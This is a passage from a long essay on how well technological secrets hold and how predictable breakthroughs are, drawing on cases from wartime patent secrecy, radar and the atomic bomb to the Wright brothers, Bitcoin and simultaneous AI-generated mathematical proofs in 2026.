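Apple tried much harder to keep the iPhone secret. It separated the hardware and software teams, so that few people working on the phone saw all of it before the announcement. But outsiders could tell that Apple was likely to make a phone. It had registered the web address iphone.org in 1999 and worked with Motorola in 2005 on a phone that played songs from iTunes. Journalists and analysts predicted an Apple phone for much of 2006, often illustrating it as an iPod with a keypad or a click wheel.

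Steve Jobs announced the iPhone on 9 January 2007, almost six months before it went on sale. Apple could keep its own engineers quiet, but it had to submit the phone for approval to the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. Jobs said on stage that Apple would rather introduce the phone itself than let the regulator reveal it.

The iPhone's design still surprised Google, which was developing its Android phones at the time and whose chief executive had sat on Apple's board since August 2006. According to the journalist Fred Vogelstein, the Android team saw the announcement and gave up its plan to launch first with a phone that had a keyboard and no touchscreen. The first Android phone went on sale in October 2008, 16 months after the iPhone. Secrecy about the design probably accounts for some of that gap, since Google already knew the market was worth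 entering and could have switched to touchscreens earlier if it had known about the design.

### Inventions the US government ordered secret

All this evidence comes from firms that chose what to hide, so the effects of secrecy itself are hard to isolate. During the Second World War, however, the US government imposed secrecy on some inventions. Gross (2019), in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the patent office ordered inventors to keep secret between July 1940 and August 1945. Many concerned radar, electronics, synthetic materials or cryptography. An inventor who disclosed one without permission risked losing the patent and, from August 1941, two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The government cancelled most of the orders together in November 1945.

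Officials chose the more important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Over the long run, later patents cited the secret ones almost two-thirds more often than others of the same type and year. Gross instead compared inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years, and one filed in the summer of 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later work, it should have done so more for the patents from 1940.

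A secret patent filed in 1945 was on average 15% more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret, so the difference is unlikely to come from the filing date alone. The shortfall in citations to the earlier secret patents was greatest for inventors without government research contracts. Contractors may have had other ways to learn about one another's work.

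Secrecy also delayed products. Gross listed words that first appeared in chemical patents filed during the war and looked for them in DuPont's catalogues. Words from secret patents were significantly less likely to appear in the catalogues during the war and just after it, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

To test whether the orders worked, Gross searched Google's collection of digitised books for similar new words. Until 1945, words from the secret patents appeared no more often than words from the other patents, although the secret inventions were on average more important. After the war, use of the words from the secret patents jumped and stayed higher. This is good evidence that the orders kept sensitive technology out of print for as long as five years, several times longer than Mansfield's firms could expect to keep a secret from rivals.

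It is weaker evidence about what enemies and allies knew, because books would not reveal a spy such as Julius Rosenberg, who in 1944 gave Soviet intelligence a proximity fuse, which detonates a shell near its target. Wartime censorship also helped the secrecy orders work, as did inventors, who mostly wanted their own side to win. The US government still issues secrecy orders in peacetime, though less often, and 5,792 were in force in 2018.

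## How often do several groups reach the same invention independently?

Many discoveries before public-key cryptography were also made independently by more than one person. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such discoveries and inventions. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. In most of the listed cases, the discoveries came within a decade of each other, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

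By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases of multiple discovery, in which several people make the same discovery independently. As (Roughly) Daily recounts, he also observed that people had been arriving independently at the idea of multiple discovery itself since the early nineteenth century. Merton thought multiple discoveries were normal and that a discovery with only one discoverer needed explaining. He argued that some discoveries have only one discoverer because other scientists drop the same work when they see the result in print, so nobody learns how close they were.

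Lemley, a law professor, extended the argument to famous inventions in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Robert Fulton, for instance, was one of eight people who developed steamboats, and he patented his steamboat decades after some of the others. Lemley also cites evidence that 90–98% of modern American patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That figure is weak evidence about inventions in general, since people sue only over patents valuable enough to justify a lawsuit.

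### Problems with the lists

Whether two people invented the same thing depends on how one describes it. Joseph Swan's early electric lamps in England had a thick carbon rod with low resistance. Thomas Edison's had a thin filament with high resistance, which let one power station feed many lamps through affordable copper wires. Both men independently invented a lamp that worked by heating carbon in a glass bulb, but the lamp as a way to light a city was arguably Edison's alone for a while.

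IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) accuses Mark Lemley of wrongly assuming that simultaneous inventors had the same invention. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), also say he has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and penicillin. To measure lead time, the invention should be defined strictly, because a rival has caught up only when its version does the same job.

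Near-simultaneous discoverers have also often read the same things. Darwin and Wallace worked independently of each other, but both took the idea of a struggle for existence from Thomas Malthus's essay on population. This shared source weakens the claim that their discovery was inevitable, but it doesn't help anyone trying to keep a discovery secret, because the source is already public.

A list of coincidences also cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to estimate the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the risk of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a database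 before publication, found that 2.9% of protein structures had more than one independent discoverer. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

But important discoveries attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the biology data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that most papers and patents have no second group that would have made the same discovery, but ideas people can recognise in advance as important probably do.

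### The Poisson model

A simple model shows how duplication depends on the number of people trying. Suppose 20 teams each have a 5% chance of making a discovery, and none knows what the others are doing. On average one team succeeds, but the actual number may be zero, one or several. With many teams and small chances, that number approximately follows the Poisson distribution. If the mean is $\mu$, the probability of exactly $k$ discoverers is

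$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

For $\mu = 1$, the probability of no discoverer is $e^{-1} = 0.368$, and the probability of exactly one is also 0.368. That leaves 0.264 for two or more. Histories contain only discoveries that somebody made, so the share of those with at least two discoverers is

$$\frac{0.264}{1 - 0.368} = 0.418,$$

or about 42%. For any mean, the share is $1 - \mu/(e^{\mu} - 1)$.

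| Mean number of discoverers | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Merton's cases included 179 with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed that a mean of $\mu = 1$ roughly fits them. In the model, the ratio of triples to doubles is $\mu/3$, which implies a mean of about 0.85. The ratio of quadruples to triples is $\mu/4$, which implies about 1.3. The psychologist Dean Simonton also worked from Ogburn and Thomas's list and, according to Kelly (2010), concluded that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

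Clancy's 2–3% for ordinary papers corresponds to a mean of about 0.05, roughly 20 times lower than the estimate from Merton's data. The gap arises because Merton collected famous multiples, while the surveys covered papers in general. No single mean fits all discoveries. A great many probably have a very low mean, and a few widely sought ones have a high mean.

The model also assumes that each team succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a new instrument or a widely read paper helps all of them at once, so successes come in clusters.

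The model also leaves out the effect of publication, which stops some duplicate work. When the US patent office began publishing pending applications, later applications that overlapped with them fell by 5–15%, according to research that Clancy cites. Rivals who do not know that a problem has been solved in secret keep working on it, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography. A secret invention may therefore be more likely than a published one to have a second inventor.

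### Radar, the magnetron and the jet engine

Radar is a good test because several governments hid their work on it from one another in the 1930s. At least eight countries developed it in secret: Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Soviet engineers detected radio waves reflected from an aircraft in January 1934, and German engineers were detecting ships by that autumn. Robert Page of the US Naval Research Laboratory detected an aircraft with radio pulses that December. On 26 February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins detected a British bomber using a BBC transmitter.

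Each side underestimated the others' radar. In August 1939 the crew of a German airship flew along the British coast to listen for radar signals but failed to recognise them. In 1940 many British scientists still doubted that Germany had radar.

The national teams worked separately, but they drew on the same open science. A German inventor patented a radio device for detecting ships in 1904. In 1925 Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve bounced radio pulses off the upper atmosphere to measure its height. By the mid-1930s, fast bombers had also given every air force a reason to want early warning.

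The cavity magnetron is a more surprising case of independent invention, because it was a specific device and not just a general idea. It produces powerful radio waves about 10 centimetres long, which allow a radar set small enough for an aircraft to send out a narrow beam. John Randall and Harry Boot first ran theirs at the University of Birmingham on 21 February 1940. It produced about 400 watts, and improved versions soon reached pulses of more than 10 kilowatts. Two Soviet engineers had obtained about 300 watts from a similar device in 1936–37, and published the design in 1940. A Japanese team had reached about 500 watts by 1939. Hans Hollmann had applied for a patent on a related design in Berlin in 1935.

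Randall and Boot seem not to have known about any of this. Britain's advantage was that it developed the device quickly and put it into service. The United States and Germany are not further examples of independent discovery, because Britain gave the Americans a magnetron in September 1940 and the Germans recovered one from a crashed bomber near Rotterdam in February 1943.

The jet engine is a weaker case of independent invention. Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent in January 1930. The Air Ministry did not classify it, so anyone could read it from 1932. Hans von Ohain began his own work in Germany a few years later. He maintained that he had not known of Whittle's, but the published patent makes it hard to rule out an indirect influence. Whittle ran an engine in April 1937, and von Ohain ran a hydrogen-fuelled demonstration model the same year. The first German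 jet aircraft flew on 27 August 1939, just over 20 months before the first British one on 15 May 1941, but Germany had little or no lead in ground tests.

### The paired AI proofs of 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by their own accounts on the same day. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which $n$ switches must be set on or off to satisfy a list of rules, each requiring at least one of three switches to be in a particular position. According to the hypothesis, even the best possible method takes an amount of work that grows exponentially with $n$.

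Both companies found methods whose running time grows slightly more slowly. The difference has no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ switches.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI dates its proof to 16 October and a computer check of it to the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October. Within hours, Anthropic released a paper stating that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), the paper describes OpenAI's similar result as independent and from the same period. If the dates are right, the two results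 came less than a day apart and ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so neither model could have copied the other company's published proof.

The proofs are very similar. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* calls them almost identical and quotes Impagliazzo saying he was completely shocked that it all happened on the same day. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) derives the same consequence from a theorem in OpenAI's paper and from analogous results in Anthropic's. The similarity could be due to a leak, but it could also be because the models had learned from much the same literature and took the most natural route.

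The coincidence is less surprising if both companies were working through famous open problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI had just tried a new model on about 4,000 of them and solved roughly a tenth.

A rumour can also lead several groups to work on similar problems at the same time, even if it reveals no method. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after its researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions worth a million dollars each. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher, had been working on fluid equations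 for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that they contacted OpenAI after hearing rumours themselves, and learned that it had a team using a similar approach on a related problem. Because a rumour prompted OpenAI's effort, it was not fully independent, even if OpenAI received no part of their proof.

The evidence of independence is better for VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Valiant conjectured that the permanent, unlike the determinant, cannot be calculated quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November, Anthropic about six hours earlier. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes that the proofs differ in their approaches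 and some of their parts. Six hours would normally be far too short to devise and check a different proof, though perhaps not for a company that can run thousands of AI agents at once.

OpenAI published first in October, and Anthropic published first in November. In both cases the second company probably had its proof ready and released it when it saw the other's.

### How long one group can stay alone

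These rates of duplication have a direct consequence for lead time. If $h$ is the chance that a rival makes the discovery in any given year, the median lead is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-h)} \text{ years}.$$

If the chance of someone else making the same discovery is 2.5% a year, roughly the rate for ordinary papers, it takes 27 years to reach even odds that someone has. At 10%, which Clancy uses to illustrate an important idea, it takes between six and seven years, and at 50% it takes one year. A developer hiding something that many capable groups want should therefore expect a short lead, however good its security. But the wait can be long even for a famous case of independent discovery. Darwin had worked out natural selection by about 1838 and told only a few people, and Wallace did not reach it until 1858.

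Some inventors had no rivals because few others thought the idea was worth pursuing. According to Written Description (2011), Lemley treats the photocopier as an exception to his rule. Chester Carlson made his first copy in 1938 and spent years trying to interest companies in the invention. His patents were public, so secrecy doesn't explain why he had no rivals.

Political isolation can have a similar effect. During the First World War, scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share, and the topics of the two sides' papers became less similar. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such questions. This suggests that isolated groups don't always rediscover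 the same things, although the most important results may have crossed the border or been discovered on both sides.

Deliberate secrecy lasted longest with the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and midwives in London. In the early seventeenth century they invented forceps that could deliver a baby stuck in the birth canal. They openly advertised that they could deliver these babies but hid how they did it, which kept them ahead for about a century. They reportedly carried the forceps in a large closed box and blindfolded the mother. Other practitioners knew that the family had some special method, but nobody showed an independent equivalent until around 1720, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn presented his own instrument in Paris.

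## How much of a breakthrough is visible beforehand as gradual progress?

An outsider without access to a laboratory can still look at how fast ships, guns or computers have improved. If new technologies usually continue old trends, that record gives some warning even when the developer says nothing. The most systematic attempt to check whether they do is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a research group that wanted to know how suddenly advanced AI might arrive.

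### Measuring a jump

The researchers define a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted, and they express it in years. Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If $y_0$ is the old record, $y_1$ the new one, $r$ the old yearly rate and $t$ the number of years between the two records,

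$$D = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - t.$$

For a trend that grows by a constant percentage each year, the logarithms of the two records take the place of the records themselves.

Some records are so short or erratic that no new data point could be very surprising. One researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calls the jumps that passed this test "robust".

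The group looked at 38 trends and found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its past trend. Ten of these events clearly put a measure more than a century ahead.

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
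| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
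| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several famous inventions are missing. Penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, and chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018.

The size of each jump depends on the earlier trend one assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its jump falls from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13 if one assumes that ships had been growing along a steeper, hyperbolic curve.

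### How common are big jumps?

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. That share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, because AI Impacts had collected about 90 suggestions from readers, friends and a public bounty, and picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, large, robust jumps accounted for only about 14% of total progress on average.

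Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities looked big, including those in printing, aluminium, radio and transistors. Sempere guessed that a third of these twelve would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or four of the 50 technologies (8%).

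The 32% and the 8% measure different things. AI Impacts counted individual trends with usable numbers, while Sempere counted whole technologies, with or without numbers. He judged most of them from their Wikipedia articles. A broad field such as robotics also has more chances to produce a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. AI Impacts had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and confirmed a large jump in three, so the guess of one in three looks reasonable, though eight cases are very few.

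AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, based on an earlier stage of the research, called jumps of more than ten years' progress rare. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that they were more common than that, though still not very common. The earlier assessment also left out measures that start from zero, such as the distance a powered aeroplane can fly. Such measures have no earlier trend to break, so the method cannot assess some of the inventions that people find most startling.

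### The bomb on a graph

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its relative effectiveness was about 4,500. According to Grace, the relative effectiveness of explosives had risen from about 0.5 to about 2 over the previous thousand years.

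Going from 0.5 to 2 means doubling twice, so the old trend doubled every 500 years. At that rate, getting from 2 to 4,500 would have taken

$$500 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{4500}{2}\right) \approx 5{,}600 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 on other assumptions. A straight line through the same round numbers would give three million years. The exact figure means little, but the jump is enormous in every case.

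It disappears if one looks at cost. In 2014 dollars, making one more early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. With the cost of the factories included, the first nine bombs worked out at $111,000 a ton. (The TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb, so conventional bombing was dearer than it looks here.)

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest in whatever people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements, and that tracking measures that change smoothly can help avoid surprises. This would not have helped in 1940, when a general who followed the price of explosives would have forecast it fairly well without knowing that a single aircraft would soon be able to destroy a city.

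There was no sign of the atomic bomb in the history of explosives, but there was in nuclear physics, which newspapers were reporting on in 1939. An invention can have public precursors even when the trends its future users follow show no gradual progress towards it.

The bomb also started a much faster trend. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) reports that by 1960 the best weapons were five million times as powerful as TNT for their weight, which means that power for weight doubled about every 18 months. It seems common for a jump and a change of speed to happen together. In the larger study, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of speed, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this comparison quickly and says it needs checking.

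### Jumps one could have seen coming

Until 1919, liners were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Their average speed was 106 knots, about four times that of the record-holding liner. AI Impacts counts this as 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

Yet aircraft had been getting faster gradually before 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach perhaps 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aircraft gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When they could finally fly far enough to cross, the record jumped to reflect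 all the speed they had gained.

The jump in speed would have been smaller over a narrower sea. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in July 1909 at a little over 30 knots, perhaps a third faster than the quickest ferries.

Anyone who had plotted the range of aircraft year by year could have estimated when an aircraft would be able to cross the Atlantic, and roughly how fast it would fly. Some people evidently expected the crossing, because the *Daily Mail* had offered a prize for it in 1913, and four teams were competing for the prize in 1919.

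The jump in 1957 was even more predictable in size, because physics more or less fixed it. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball. If one ignores the air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees with speed $v$ travels a distance $R = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Its speed over the ground is $v/\sqrt{2}$, and for a crossing of 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres, that comes to

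$$\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{9.8 \times 2{,}600{,}000}{2}} \approx 3{,}600 \text{ metres per second},$$

or roughly 7,000 knots. A slower missile falls into the sea. The Lockheed Constellation had set a record of 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile able to cross at all was bound to beat aircraft by a huge margin. Grace points out that somebody who watched rockets improving faster than aircraft could have forecast the jump. Working out which country would get there first, and in which month, was another matter, since the Soviet Union developed its missile in secret.

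### Poor first versions

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), Rick Korzekwa, who also worked on the study, looks for patterns in how major technologies arrive. The most striking is that the first version is usually terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks.

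This is probably because people racing for a milestone sacrifice other goals to reach it. Theodore Maiman's rivals in the race to build the first laser were working on designs that were more useful but harder to get right.

New technologies tend to improve quickly after they first appear. The intensity of the brightest artificial lights doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for 15 years after the laser appeared in 1960.

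Korzekwa also finds that lesser-known advances often come shortly before a famous one. During the Second World War, for example, the Manhattan Project used explosives to produce argon flashes brighter than any earlier lamp. Such advances often shrank or removed the jump that the researchers had expected from the famous invention. This pattern may not mean much, because progress in almost everything was speeding up between 1700 and 1950, so any invention of that period would follow a burst of progress.

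Even with these advances, experts usually disagreed until the end about what would work. Few of the researchers trying to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought their bomb would fail completely. Early signs can therefore be public without anyone being sure what they mean. Korzekwa presents all these patterns as impressions and estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

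The atomic bomb is the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little uranium-235 or plutonium, so they solved most of the practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks that without these pressures they would probably have built a device that was useless as a weapon. A trial bomb could have been far too big to carry, even if the need for a critical mass rules out a small, weak one. The first full-scale hydrogen device, which the United States exploded in November 1952, weighed more than 70 tonnes and needed its own refrigeration plant.

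Korzekwa says secrecy was one of the pressures on the project that made this exception more likely. A developer who reveals nothing until the product works well can hide the embarrassing early models, as the inventor in *Ex Machina* did. But most developers need the money, customers and advice that an early model attracts.

### Gradual for whom?

The essayist Gwern Branwen, commenting on Sempere's estimate, argued that the distinction between gradual and sudden progress is close to useless. With enough archives, hindsight and choice of variables, a historian can draw a smooth line through almost anything. The number of people infected in an epidemic also follows a smooth curve, but that doesn't help a government that notices it late. Even if a few specialists watched a number rise without knowing what it would lead to, everyone else was still taken by surprise. Gwern would rather ask whether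 a change was sudden for other large groups and the decisions they had to make. European ships improved over centuries, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs, who had seen none of the earlier ones.

Sempere replied that the estimate had not hidden sudden jumps, since it found big discontinuities in nearly a quarter of the technologies, and that it had also considered effects on others. Radar improved in many small steps during the war, but Sempere still classed it as a discontinuity because it improved so fast, and noted that radar greatly reduced the effectiveness of German submarines.

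Two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have the same disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's side with an imaginary machine whose IQ triples every year. Its builders see the same rate of progress each year, but the increase from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

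Christiano argues that if somebody can build an impressive thing now, somebody could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and people would have noticed that too. The argument works best in fields where a lot of money is at stake. Motorists put up with bad cars for years before cars replaced horses. But investors in buggy-whip makers may have paid little attention to cars because the early ones were so bad.

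Gwern is right that a smooth curve drawn afterwards proves very little about what people could have known. A better test is whether anyone used the trend at the time. The Atlantic flight passes, because a newspaper had offered money for it six years earlier. The atomic bomb passes only in part, and only if the trend is in physics rather than explosives.

### Jumps without secrets and secrets without jumps

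A discontinuity in performance does not imply secrecy, since at least six of the ten great jumps happened in public. The company that owned the *Great Eastern* sold 3,000 tickets to people who wanted to watch the launch, and New York held a parade for the first Atlantic cable. Germany hid the Paris Gun, and the atomic bomb and the Soviet missile were also secret.

The 1987 superconductor falls in between. Paul Chu of the University of Houston announced in February that his group had found a material that superconducts above 90 kelvin (about –180°C), but he withheld the formula until his paper appeared on 2 March. The manuscript had the symbol for ytterbium in place of the one for yttrium, and rumours of an ytterbium compound soon spread. Chu blamed a typing error. A group in Beijing independently found the same material and announced its ingredients before his paper was out.

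A secret device is not always a great advance. The first British magnetron, for instance, was only slightly more powerful than an earlier Soviet one. Stealth aircraft were a far bigger step, but they also grew out of published research.

### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers had plenty of help from earlier work, although Yudkowsky cites them as a sudden case because they built the first aeroplane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging an earlier one. In May 1899 Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in Washington asking for everything it had on flight, and received pamphlets and a reading list. The brothers began with tables of wing lift by Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. They took the braced double wing from a glider by Octave Chanute, an engineer in Chicago who collected results from experimenters in several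 countries and passed them on. Chanute and the Wrights exchanged hundreds of letters, and he visited their camp.

At first the brothers shared their results too. Wilbur lectured to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, and the lecture appeared in print. That summer their glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a small wind tunnel and tested up to 200 model wings. Their most original idea was to control the aircraft by twisting its wings, combined with a movable rudder from 1902.

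The Wright brothers became more guarded when they saw they were close to success, and applied for a patent in March 1903. On 17 December they made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. The first lasted 12 seconds and the last 59.

The news leaked within a day. The *Virginian-Pilot*, a newspaper in Norfolk, Virginia, learned of the brothers' telegram home and reported a flight of three miles, though the longest flight had been 852 feet. The following May the brothers invited reporters to a field near Dayton, Ohio, but the engine malfunctioned and the reporters left unimpressed. The first published eyewitness account of a full circle in the air appeared in a beekeeping magazine in January 1905.

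That October they flew 24 miles in 39 minutes. They then stopped flying for two and a half years and refused to show the machine to anyone who had not signed a contract to buy it. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the story, reasoning that American reporters would have found out about such flights. It wrote to witnesses and accepted the story within months. Many Europeans remained sceptical until 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew near Le Mans in France.

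Seen from Dayton, the Wright brothers' progress was gradual, with flights growing from 12 seconds to 39 minutes in less than two years and many crashes along the way. Spectators at Le Mans saw a machine that could already bank and turn as no French aeroplane could. News of the invention had got out within about a day, but disbelief hid it more effectively than a guard would have, for more than four years.

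The Wrights' lead was also fairly long. They first flew a circle in September 1904, and Henri Farman flew the first officially observed circle in Europe in January 1908, three years and four months later. Farman's success was not entirely independent, because Chanute had described the Wrights' gliders to French enthusiasts in 1903. The French copied the general shape at first but did not understand the controls.

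### Bitcoin

Bitcoin comes closer to the story of the lone inventor. On 31 October 2008 somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto sent a cryptography mailing list a nine-page paper on electronic money that needs no bank. Nakamoto, whose identity is still secret, had been writing the software privately for about a year and a half.

The difficulty with digital money is that anyone can copy a file and spend it twice. Nakamoto's solution combined several published ideas.

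1. The owner of a coin signs each payment with a digital signature, an application of public-key cryptography.
2. Computers on the network gather payments into blocks. Each block contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can alter an old payment without redoing every later block. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had published this way of linking records in 1991.
3. To add a block, a computer has to find a number that gives the block a fingerprint starting with many zeros. If the fingerprint must begin with $k$ zero bits, this takes about $2^k$ attempts, while checking the answer takes one. Adam Back had proposed such puzzles in 1997 as a defence against junk email. Bitcoin began with $k = 32$, or about four billion attempts.
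4. Whoever finds the number receives new coins, and everyone accepts the chain that took the most work. A cheat would therefore need more computing power than all the honest participants together.

The last step was the main novelty, but Wei Dai had described something similar in 1998. In his proposal, "b-money", people create money by solving puzzles and keep a shared record of who owns it. Nakamoto apparently learned of b-money only in August 2008, when Back pointed out the resemblance.

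Bitcoin, the first working system of its kind, appeared suddenly, but its economic importance grew in public over years. Astral Codex Ten reports Yudkowsky's argument that a year before Bitcoin, no currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling 10% as many transactions. This is true, but Bitcoin handled almost no trade in its first year. In May 2010 a programmer in Florida paid 10,000 bitcoins, then worth about $40, for two pizzas.

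Nakamoto published the Bitcoin paper two months before the network started in January 2009, and released the source code within days of the start. In one of the first replies on the mailing list, a reader wrote that the system did not seem able to grow to the required size. Very few readers of the list did anything with the design, although they could read all of it.

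## How often does secrecy hold, and what decides it?

Nobody knows what percentage of secret projects stay secret, because nobody can count the ones that still are. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares the problem to toupees, since people notice only the bad ones. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because historians write about atomic bombs far more often than about secret improvements in ordinary manufacturing.

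To give a single rate, we would also need a single definition of "secret". The Manhattan Project hid its existence from most Americans but not from the Soviet government, and it kept the details of implosion out of print for years after Soviet physicists had them. Some secrets only need to last a short time. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that a conspiracy has not necessarily failed if it is exposed after the plotters get what they wanted.

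### Countries that tried to hide a bomb

The countries that have tried to build nuclear weapons, nearly all of them since 1945, are the nearest thing to a defined sample. The selection problem is smaller here because there are few such countries, their programmes leave physical traces, and intelligence agencies have spent decades looking for them. A government that gave up early could still be keeping its attempt secret.

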